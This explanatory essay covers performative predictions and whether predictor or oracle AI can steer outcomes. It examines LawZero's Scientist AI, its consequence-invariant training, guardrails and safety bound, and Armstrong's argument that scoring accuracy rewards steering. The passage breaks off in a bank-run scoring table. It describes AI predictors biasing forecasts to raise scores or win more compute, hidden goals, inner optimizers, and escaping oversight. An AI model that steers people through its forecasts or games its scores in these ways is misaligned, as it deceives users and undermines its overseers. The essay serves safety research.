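# Whether AI systems that only predict or propose plans can steer the world dangerously

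## How a forecast or a plan can change what happens

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts once somebody announces it or acts on it. Forecasts about people often do this. A published price forecast changes how traders act, and an election forecast can change turnout. Social scientists have debated the effect for about a century. It now matters for AI safety too, because one proposal for making powerful AI safe is to build systems that only predict or advise. People would still read what these systems produce, and that could change what they do.

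The standard illustration is a bank run, from a parable in the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932 the imaginary Last National Bank is flourishing. One Wednesday a rumour that it is insolvent spreads among depositors, and they queue up to withdraw their money. The queue frightens other depositors into joining it, and within two days the rumour is true. The bank would have lasted for many years if nobody had believed the rumour. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start but sets off behaviour that makes it true. He added that the prophet can afterwards cite the ruined bank as proof of having been right from the beginning, which makes it harder to judge forecasters by their record.

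Merton contrasted self-fulfilling prophecies with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) records other names the idea has since been given, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". The term "performative prediction" is broader than Merton's "self-fulfilling prophecy" because it doesn't require the forecast to start out false or to come true.

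Some forecasts make themselves false. Merton called these "suicidal" prophecies in a footnote. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) uses a common example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist foresees a glut of wheat and publishes a forecast of sharply lower prices. So many growers believe it and put their land to other uses that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little. The forecast turns out wrong because growers believed it, even though the economist's reasoning was sound.

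### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

If people react to every forecast about themselves, as in the wheat case, perhaps no published forecast about them can be right except by luck. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern drew roughly that conclusion in 1928, arguing that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can negate itself (Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

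In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing separately about election forecasts, replied that the forecaster can also predict how the public will react to the forecast. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the price of wheat would fall to 3 dollars a bushel with no announcement. If the economist announces a price p between 0 and 10 dollars, the growers' reaction leads to an actual price of 8 − 0.6p. Announcing 3 dollars then produces a price of 6.20, so the forecast is wrong. Announcing 5 dollars produces a price of 5, so a correct public forecast exists, but it differs from the 3 dollars the economist would have forecast in private.

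The response function, f, gives what will happen for each forecast that might be announced. A forecast p that is still correct after it is announced satisfies f(p) = p and is called a fixed point of f. The old dispute is therefore about whether f must have a fixed point.

Suppose a forecast announces a single probability p, and people's reactions make the resulting probability f(p). Both lie between 0 and 1. On a graph of f(p) against p, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, so that the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any meeting point is a fixed point. This is true even if people don't react mildly or sensibly, for example if growers do the opposite of what the forecast leads everyone to expect.

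Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends the result to forecasts over many outcomes. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes that the papers needed the predicted quantity to stay within finite bounds and the response to the forecast to be continuous. Grunberg and Modigliani thought the social world normally meets both conditions, and concluded that the serious difficulties of social forecasting are those a private forecaster also faces.

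Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a health authority closes schools whenever the published probability of an outbreak reaches 0.5. The chance of an outbreak is 0.8 with schools open and 0.2 with schools closed. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, because the schools stay open, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, because they close. The curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast is correct. The same problem arises with Holmes on the train, since he switches abruptly from one station to the other according to what his pursuer expects.

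Harel, drawing on earlier critics, argues that such jumps are common enough that the theorem does not apply in many of the cases people care about. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so neither the share nor any response function for it is continuous. Newspapers print rounded percentages, and shoppers treat 39.99 dollars and 40 dollars as quite different prices. The graininess of votes hardly matters in a national election, where a forecast that misses by a fraction of one vote would be accurate enough for anyone. Thresholds in behaviour matter more, because there a tiny change in the forecast can produce a large change in the result, as with the schools. Harel concludes only that when continuity fails, a correct forecast may or may not exist, and each case has to be examined. In Harel's harder example, a forecast that an asteroid will hit the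 Earth spurs an engineer to invent a way of stopping it, a response that nobody could have written down as a function in advance.

Even when a correct public forecast exists, Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster can find it only by knowing the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and may never learn that function. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) examines whether a correct public forecast exists in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

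Perdomo's recent answer is more hopeful, and it doesn't require the response to be continuous or known in advance. The forecaster learns from observed cases and may draw the published number at random. The standard of correctness is slightly different, in that the errors must average out to nearly zero under each of a chosen set of statistical tests. In the outbreak example, a forecaster could publish 0.499 and 0.500 equally often. Outbreaks would follow 80% of the 0.499 forecasts and 20% of the 0.500 forecasts. A reader who treats the two numbers as the same would see outbreaks about half the time, as forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently find a forecasting rule that passes the tests for any response, provided that the outcomes stay within a bounded range. He also proves that a rule can pass the tests and still be nearly worthless, because it may explain none of the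 variation in outcomes.

So Morgenstern's general claim was too strong. Correct public forecasts exist for a large class of cases, and forecasters can often find something close to them. But there may be several correct forecasts for the same case, so accuracy alone may not keep a forecaster harmless.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn Merton's story into an equation. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the number when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

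f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero exactly when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and at those three values f(p) = p. If the paper prints a 10% chance of a run, the chance is 10%, and if it prints 90%, the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are honest and perfectly calibrated, but depositors at the same bank, with the same money in its vault, face nine times the risk in the second case.

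The three forecasts differ in whether small errors shrink or grow. Suppose that each day the paper prints the probability of a run that resulted from yesterday's figure. If it starts at 0.5, the next figures are 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and they keep falling towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the next figures are 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and they keep rising towards 0.9. Any starting figure below 0.6 eventually leads to a calm bank, and any figure above it leads to a probable run.

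The slope of f at each fixed point explains the pattern. Close to a fixed point, each round of revision multiplies the remaining error by the slope there. The error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1, which makes the fixed point stable, and grows if the slope is outside that range. Differentiating f gives the following values.

| Correct forecast | Slope of f | What becomes of an error of 0.010 after one revision |
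|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | It shrinks to about 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | It grows to about 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | It shrinks to about 0.006 |

The forecast of 0.6 is as correct as the other two if the paper gives exactly that figure. In practice the paper would never stay at 0.6, because any error moves the next figure further away from it.

There can be several correct forecasts only if the outcome responds strongly to the forecast. If the outcome always changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of any change in the forecast, then there is exactly one correct forecast, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. There can't be two, because their outcomes would be closer together than the forecasts and so couldn't match both. In the invented wheat market, each extra dollar in the forecast lowers the price by 60 cents, and 5 dollars is the only correct forecast. In the bank example, readers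 over-react when the forecast is around 0.6, so an extra percentage point in the newspaper adds more than a percentage point to the risk.

When a forecast affects the outcome, several different forecasts can each be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money the startup raises and how hard everyone works. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 would make that number accurate, and so would announcing 0.8, though precariously. Heitzig argues that whichever number the AI gives, it decides something about the founder's world on grounds her question didn't supply. Heitzig doesn't object to the influence itself, since people consult forecasters in order to be influenced,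 but is concerned about what determines the choice of number.

### Oracles, plans and scores

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and does not act on its answers. The newspaper's AI is the simplest kind, a predictor, which outputs only a forecast, usually a probability or a number. A plan-writing oracle answers with courses of action for people to carry out. Asked how to stop a bank run, it might tell the bank's president to borrow cash, publish audited accounts and keep the doors open late. Such a plan is meant to influence what people do, whereas a forecast can influence them as a side effect.

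The difference between a forecast and a plan is small in practice. Suppose the president asks the oracle only how likely a run is if the bank borrows and how likely it is if the bank does not, then chooses the option with the lower probability. The oracle has written no plan, but its two forecasts have determined what the bank does. Oesterheld and colleagues note that forecasts used in this way are performative, because the choice of action depends on them.

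Developers also need a way of telling a predictor how well it did, and the usual tool is a proper scoring rule. This is a way of scoring forecasts under which honest reports score best, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the square of the forecast's error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event has true probability q and the forecaster reports p, the average penalty works out as

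(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero when the report is honest. The second part reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it while q is fixed. For an event with a 30% chance, an honest report has an average penalty of 0.21, and a report of 50% has one of 0.25. The same idea has a logarithmic version, and the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models is that score with its sign reversed.

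The bank example violates the condition that the report not affect the outcome. There q is f(p), so changing the report changes both parts of the penalty, and the proof that honesty scores best no longer holds. Which forecast a predictor would announce to get the best possible score is therefore a separate question from which forecasts are correct.

An AI system can steer the world without choosing its outputs by their consequences, if steering means making some outcomes more likely than they would have been without the system, whether or not anything aims at them. This matters for a common way of sorting AI systems by risk, the planning criterion, which counts systems as worrying if they choose actions by their predicted consequences. A predictor or a plan-writing oracle looks safe by that criterion if it picks its answers for some other reason, such as fit to past data. Suppose the newspaper's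 AI prints 0.9 because 0.9 matches the pattern of earlier bank runs, and no part of it has considered what readers will do next. The readers still withdraw their money, just as they would have if the AI had chosen the number to make them do so. The example leaves open whether such a system can be dangerous on the scale that people fear from powerful AI.

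## The case that a disinterested predictor is safe

The most detailed argument that a powerful predictor can be safe comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he launched in June 2025. LawZero began with $30 million and 15 staff (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025), and in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it (LawZero, 2026). Its project is the Scientist AI, a system built around what Bengio calls a disinterested predictor, one that has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

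The idea dates from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), which traced the dangers of AI agents, including an irreversible loss of human control, to the way companies now train AI. In a talk that November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared a disinterested predictor to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where a rock will fall but don't favour any landing place. He reasons that an AI system might likewise predict well without preferring any outcome.

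Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in full in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to prevent what they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They see two sources of it in current training. First, models learn to imitate human writing, and may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Then developers reward the models for answers that evaluators like, which favours outputs for their effect on people.

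LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to forecast the team's results. The player can make sure the forecast is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. To do this, the player needs both a way to influence the match and a reason to use it. A predictor whose answers people read will always have some influence, so LawZero tries to design one that has no reason to use it.

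### Separating facts from what people said

The design starts with the training data, where a process called contextualization sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved theorem. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time. This record can be true even when the statement is false, as when the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared.

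When a record contains a claim, the Scientist AI's predictor treats the claim's truth as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity whose probability it has to infer. Training must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations of why somebody made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug has a 20% chance of working before anyone reports on it, and that its maker would announce success with 90% probability if it works and 30% if it doesn't. The announcement then raises the chance that the drug works to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. A system that imitates text would learn to write that the drug works, whereas the Scientist AI's predictor should output 43%.

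In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would come to repeat the claim unless its developers corrected it afterwards. The predictor, trained on contextualized data, would learn more about the people who make the claim but would not necessarily become more likely to assert it.

Users can then ask whether something is true, not just what a person would say about it. For this to work, the predictor has to learn the difference between what is true and what people say in subjects where almost all the data are things people said. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain many people's reports at once, which is simpler than explaining each report separately. They present this as an assumption for others to test. They also list what a contextualization process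 must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

### Training towards a fixed answer

The predictor, Q, takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability. Asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it might return 0.05. The number it should return is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from updating a starting distribution on all the evidence in the dataset:

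Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here P₀ is the prior, which spreads probability broadly over possible causal models of the world and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Dₙ is a fixed set of n records. Each model gains or loses weight according to how well it accounts for the records, just as the two possibilities about the drug did after the announcement.

No computer can calculate this posterior exactly for a model of the whole world, so training has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, J, that is zero when Q agrees with Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. Part of the training removes inconsistencies, such as Q giving a statement a 70% chance and its negation 60%.

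The fixed target avoids the problem scoring rules had in the bank run, where the forecast changed the outcome it was scored against. The prior and the dataset determine the right answer before the predictor gives one. If the posterior is 0.43, an output of 0.9 is an error, and nothing readers do later can make it correct in that training run.

In this argument, "honest" means only that the predictor reports the posterior and doesn't adjust its answer to influence what happens. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or a bad prior.

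### Signals that training must exclude

A fixed target would not help much if developers let the effects of a predictor's answers influence its training in some other way. In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on what a system's deployed answers bring about. Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to the objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among saved versions of it. None of these may reward or select a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers, whether real, predicted or desired.

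Such a signal could easily slip in when a developer chooses among saved versions. Suppose two saved copies of the newspaper's AI fit past bank runs equally well, but one would print 0.6 for the bank in the earlier example and the other would print 0.9. Either forecast would be correct if printed. After deployment, the average squared-error penalty would be 0.24 for the copy that prints 0.6 and only 0.09 for the copy that prints 0.9, because a very likely run is easier to predict than an uncertain one. A developer who tried both and kept the more accurate one would therefore choose the copy that makes a run more likely, even though neither copy had planned anything. Under the rule, the developer has to choose using the data already in Dₙ.

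Anticipated feedback can give a predictor the same incentive to influence the world as real feedback. In his talk, Bengio described a predictor that models how biased answers might lead engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors. Training must not reward biased answers for that effect either. Developers may later add what happened after deployment to a larger dataset, as ordinary records, and train a new predictor on it. The current predictor's training does not reward it for influencing those records.

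The rule still allows the predictor to forecast consequences. Developers may ask it what would follow from an action, including releasing one of its own answers, and train it to answer accurately.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, as a symmetry. They consider every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, so that neither has an advantage just because of which future it favours.

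One of their examples, slightly simplified, shows what this can exclude. A point starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the predictor announces, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so requiring accuracy leaves the predictor free to choose any of them. It could forecast 75% whenever the point is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. These forecasts would all be accurate, and they would make the point drift to +10 and stay near it.

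Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that favours the right by some amount at position z must favour the left by the same amount at −z, and it can't favour either at 0. The scheme for reaching +10 favours the right at 0, so the symmetry excludes it. But the symmetry doesn't exclude a predictor that always pulls the point back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the protection is limited by the number of relevant symmetries.

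They prove that the posterior has the symmetry. A randomly initialised network almost certainly doesn't, so they require the training process to have it instead. They call this a strong requirement that is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and they haven't yet worked out exactly how the mathematical property relates to the plain rule against consequence-dependent signals.

### Answers as interventions

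A predictor that ignored the effects of its own answers would often be wrong. To account for them, it has to distinguish between observing an answer and choosing one. A reader who sees a forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run may infer that the bank is already in trouble, since the forecaster presumably had a reason for the number. The forecaster can't infer this from a number it is still considering, because publishing 90% would change what depositors do next but not the bank's current finances.

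The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation marks this difference. The expression Q(y | x, do(answer = q)) is the probability of y given x if the answer is set to q from outside, whatever the predictor would otherwise have output. Bengio and colleagues treat every deployed answer as set from outside. Training may involve estimating what would follow from an answer of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, but no training signal passes back through the answer to change the predictor.

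Fornasiere and colleagues trace the approach to earlier work on oracles. They concede that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is still an open problem, because nobody observes what would have happened if the system had given a different answer.

The system still has to release some number. Bengio and colleagues ask that it satisfy a consistency condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

The released probability should be one that the predictor still gives after allowing for the effect of releasing it. This is the fixed-point equation f(p) = p again, with the predictor's estimate of the response function in place of the true one. If the predictor has learned how the bank's depositors react, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation.

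Ordinary computer code outside the predictor, called the Scaffold, chooses among these answers. It must use explicit criteria that people have audited. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which would select 0.1 if the designers count a bank run as harm. Others include calibration on the fixed data and results on a set of tests chosen in advance. Some people would say that the Scaffold is now planning, and Heitzig would rather publish a set of answers than have anything pick one. Bengio and colleagues don't object to choosing an answer by its consequences at this point, provided that people can read the rule used to choose it.

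When no answer is consistent, the Scaffold can release the one with the smallest mismatch. In the invented school-closure case, that answer is exactly 0.5. Publishing it closes the schools, and it turns out to be 30 percentage points too high. So the procedure always produces an answer, but the answer may be inaccurate.

### Withholding risky answers

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it uses the predictor again as a guardrail. The predictor estimates the probability of a harm the designers have specified, both if the Scaffold releases the answer and if it doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise that probability by a threshold α or more, the user gets the message "no prediction" instead.

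The guardrail measures the increase in the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 1% to 2% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a specified harm. If we assume, for illustration, that the chance of harm would be 1% if no answer were given, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds by about 3.75, and the Scaffold would withhold it.

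The comparison holds only if giving no answer is the cautious option. A forecaster who withholds a flood warning may do more damage than one who issues it, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis. The guardrail also depends on the same predictor that produced the answer, so if training has made that predictor underestimate harm, the guardrail will underestimate it too.

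### The safety bound

Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so the developer ends up with one of a vast number of imperfect predictors, some of which could be dangerous. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance of getting a dangerous one.

The designers first fix a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on the acceptable risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H above that limit, compared with a system that always stays silent. The proof groups predictors into bands according to J, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. At every step of training,

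chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of randomly initialised networks in any band that are dangerous before training. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. Suppose, for illustration, that R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

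After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. How reassuring the bound is depends on C_bad and R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be directly computed in practice.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm takes coordination. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose replies the predictor screens. To cause severe harm to many healthy users, the predictor would have to pass a long series of damaging replies as safe. Suppose there are 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, and 1% of predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio made the same argument about Go in his talk. If only one move in a hundred is good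 and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer the chatbot figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But nearly all of the figure's size comes from treating errors in the 10,000 replies as independent. A predictor that underrates slow psychological damage would make the same mistake in every reply, and one general bias of that sort need not be rare. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot without raising J much. As a safeguard, the design gives questions about harm substantial weight in training, so that such a bias should raise J noticeably.

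The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariant training. A search that finds a rare target reliably needs some signal of getting closer, and this training provides none that points towards harm. What remains is accident. Dangerous networks might happen to have unusual gradients, for example, and training might favour networks with such gradients for unrelated reasons. The appendix combines both factors into a bound on the dangerous fraction of each band, here with simplified symbols:

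dangerous fraction ≤ exp(K + M + log N − dΨ).

The term dΨ measures how rare the harmful patterns of error are, where d is roughly the astronomically large number of questions the predictor can answer. N counts the different patterns that would cause the harm. M allows for random starting networks that are already biased towards these patterns, and K allows for training that accidentally makes them more likely. Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to depend on the number of errors the harm requires, which should be far smaller than d. If so, dΨ dominates and the fraction is tiny. They don't prove this for any particular harm.

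The parts of the argument therefore stand on different footings:

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| The bound holds for a given C_bad | Proved |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of a signal favouring harm |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the coordination that serious harm needs |
| The trained predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
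| The posterior behind a guardrail is safe enough | Assumed, and needing a check for each use |

The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the claim about C_bad. If the predictor approaches the posterior and the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit. But developers will only ever deploy predictors that fall short of the limit, and the result doesn't show that any of those are safe. It also still needs the last assumption in the table, which is harder to meet than it looks because the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

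### Harms outside the argument

The bound concerns one kind of risk, that a predictor acquires hidden goals during training. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Their guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact.

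The exclusion of agents matters in practice because the Scaffold may call on an untrusted agent and use the predictor only to screen its actions. The whole system then acts in the world even though the predictor doesn't. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as the direction of LawZero's current research.

Another limit is that a single published number can start a bank run. No long series of coordinated errors is needed, so the reasoning for why dangerous predictors are rare doesn't apply. The theorem would still be true with a bank run as H, but R_shell might be large. Protection would then depend on the guardrail, which requires that the designers listed bank runs as a harm and that the predictor estimates depositors' reactions well. The argument is much stronger for a predictor that makes coordinated errors over thousands of answers than for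 one that does damage with a single honest forecast.

### Objections and replies

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), Bengio and other colleagues had earlier studied a guardrail that rejects any action that is too risky under the most cautious plausible theory of the world. They proved that, with high probability, the true risk stays below that cautious estimate, provided the true theory is among those the system considers and starts with positive probability. Statisticians call this condition realizability.

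*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the earlier result, objects that if the condition fails, no part of the guarantee still holds. Confirming the condition for a system with open-ended uses would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who could check that would have little need for the guarantee.

The 2026 paper also requires that at least one of the models the predictor considers be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by making the class of models enormous. It includes causal models of any length written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, so every known scientific theory should fit, and each model starts with some probability. This reasonably answers the worry that the class might leave out the truth, but it doesn't show that the predictor will give the truth much weight after seeing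 a finite dataset.

The newer bound is also less exposed to the objection, because its proof doesn't use realizability. It defines danger by the posterior's estimate of harm rather than by the true risk. But this means that neither the guardrail nor the definition of a dangerous predictor accounts for a hazard that the posterior misses. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards.

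A network could develop an inner optimizer, an internal process that pursues a goal training never rewarded. The network might then give sensible answers almost everywhere and bias only those that decide what the guardrail lets through. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Part of their reply relies on the Explainer, a companion component that proposes plain-language statements to account for an answer. The predictor then rates the probability of each statement. A hidden goal would either show up in those statements, where auditors could find it, or require many coordinated errors without a visible explanation. Such errors raise J and are assumed to be rare under R_shell.

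So the reply depends on the same unproved claim about rarity as the theorem does. Bengio and colleagues also concede that they haven't fully solved eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model's outputs to match what it internally represents as true. The Explainer's sentences may leave out some of what a network represents. In his talk, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, he expects that users could trust the predictor whenever its confidence is high, though it may sometimes output "I don't know". A guardrail can refuse in those cases.

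When an audience member asked which part might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the latent statements would drift in meaning. A sentence such as "this will harm someone" might come to mean something slightly different inside the system. He proposed comparing how the system uses such sentences with how ordinary language models use them.

A hidden goal could also enter through the data, if the best explanation of the records involved a malicious agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest posterior would then assign a high probability to harm from that agent, which would make the guardrail more likely to block answers.

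An AI system that only studies a fixed dataset may lose out to systems that run experiments and learn from the results, as scientists do. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold, or people, can search databases, run simulations and carry out experiments. The predictor then receives the results as context for the next question, without any reward for steering the world. They also argue that contextualized data contain everything in ordinary training text plus information about its sources, so a good predictor could in principle match a language model at predicting the next word.

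*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mentions the related criticism that nobody can infer causes without acting. The dataset can include the results of past experiments, such as medical trials, so the predictor needn't start from correlations alone. For experiments nobody has run, the predictor would depend on the rest of the system.

Even so, the safety rules have drawbacks. The predictor can't learn from deployment until the next training run, while a competitor may do so at once. Bengio and colleagues also say that they would not start the predictor from an existing language model, which gives up the work already put into those models. They don't claim to have shown that a predictor trained this way can keep up with competitors, and they describe its predictive ability as an engineering requirement that the paper doesn't test.

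### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not yet published results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. In November 2026, the only experimental study listed on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could often identify the sentence with perfect accuracy. This finding is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it doesn't test any part of the design described above.

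Work on the components has begun, and in July LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate them at scale. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first be used as a guardrail that monitors other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocks actions it rates as too likely to cause harm.

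The 2026 paper proposes tests to run once predictors exist. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar values of J. Finding many within one such band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the search could have missed some, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests alone can't certify the claim.

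## The case that rewarding accuracy rewards steering

LawZero's design keeps the effects of published forecasts out of training. A more obvious way to train a forecaster is to publish its forecasts and reward it when they turn out to be right. A forecaster trained this way can raise its score either by forecasting better or by making the world easier to forecast.

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used the example of a donor to show how far demanding accuracy can move a forecast. The donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but could give anything up to £2,000,000. Before handing over the cheque, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then tears up the cheque and gives one pound less than the charity predicted. The only accurate prediction is £0, because the donor can't give less than that, so a charity that insists on accuracy gets nothing. If the donor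 instead gives one pound more than the prediction, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000, the most the donor can give.

The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either answer, and a donor who gave a penny less would have the same effect as one who gave a pound less. On a graph, the stingy donor's response function runs parallel to the diagonal and just below it, so the two meet only at the bottom end. Armstrong thought few real donors would be so easily swayed. He expected self-confirming predictions mostly where the outcome was already uncertain, as it sometimes is in politics.

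He was more worried about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a million-dollar company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that the AI has foreseen some fatal problem and close the company. Profit is then zero, as forecast. If the answer is ten million dollars, the owner may search the company's projects for one that could earn that much, find a wild gamble, and cancel everything else to fund it. With the extra money, the gamble may pay off.

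Armstrong accepted that a simple predictor without a good model of the world would be unlikely to hit on such a number. He feared that a system would learn to steer gradually. Everyday forecasts also change behaviour a little, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn which forecasts are most self-fulfilling and slowly get better at influencing people. This can happen only if steering improves the system's score.

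### The best score in the bank run

In the bank example, it does. Take the quadratic score, a version of the squared-error penalty turned round so that higher is better. If the newspaper announces a probability p and the chance of a run becomes f, the average score is

S = 1 − 2f + 4pf − 2p².

An honest forecast of 0.1 makes f equal to 0.1, so the score is 1 − 0.2 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.82. An honest forecast of 0.9 scores 1 − 1.8 + 3.24 − 1.62, which is also 0.82. Now suppose the newspaper announces that a run is certain. The response function gives

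f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946,

and the score is 1 − 1.892 + 3.784 − 2 = 0.892. No other announcement scores as high. The forecast is false, since the bank still has a 5.4% chance of escaping, but it beats both of the honest forecasts that were tied for first place.

The score equals 1 minus twice the squared-error penalty. That penalty is the sum of (p − f)² for error and f(1 − f) for uncertainty, so any gain in the score comes from reducing at least one of them.

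| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.0027 | 0.0753 | 0.844 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.820 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.520 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.820 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.0029 | 0.0511 | 0.892 |

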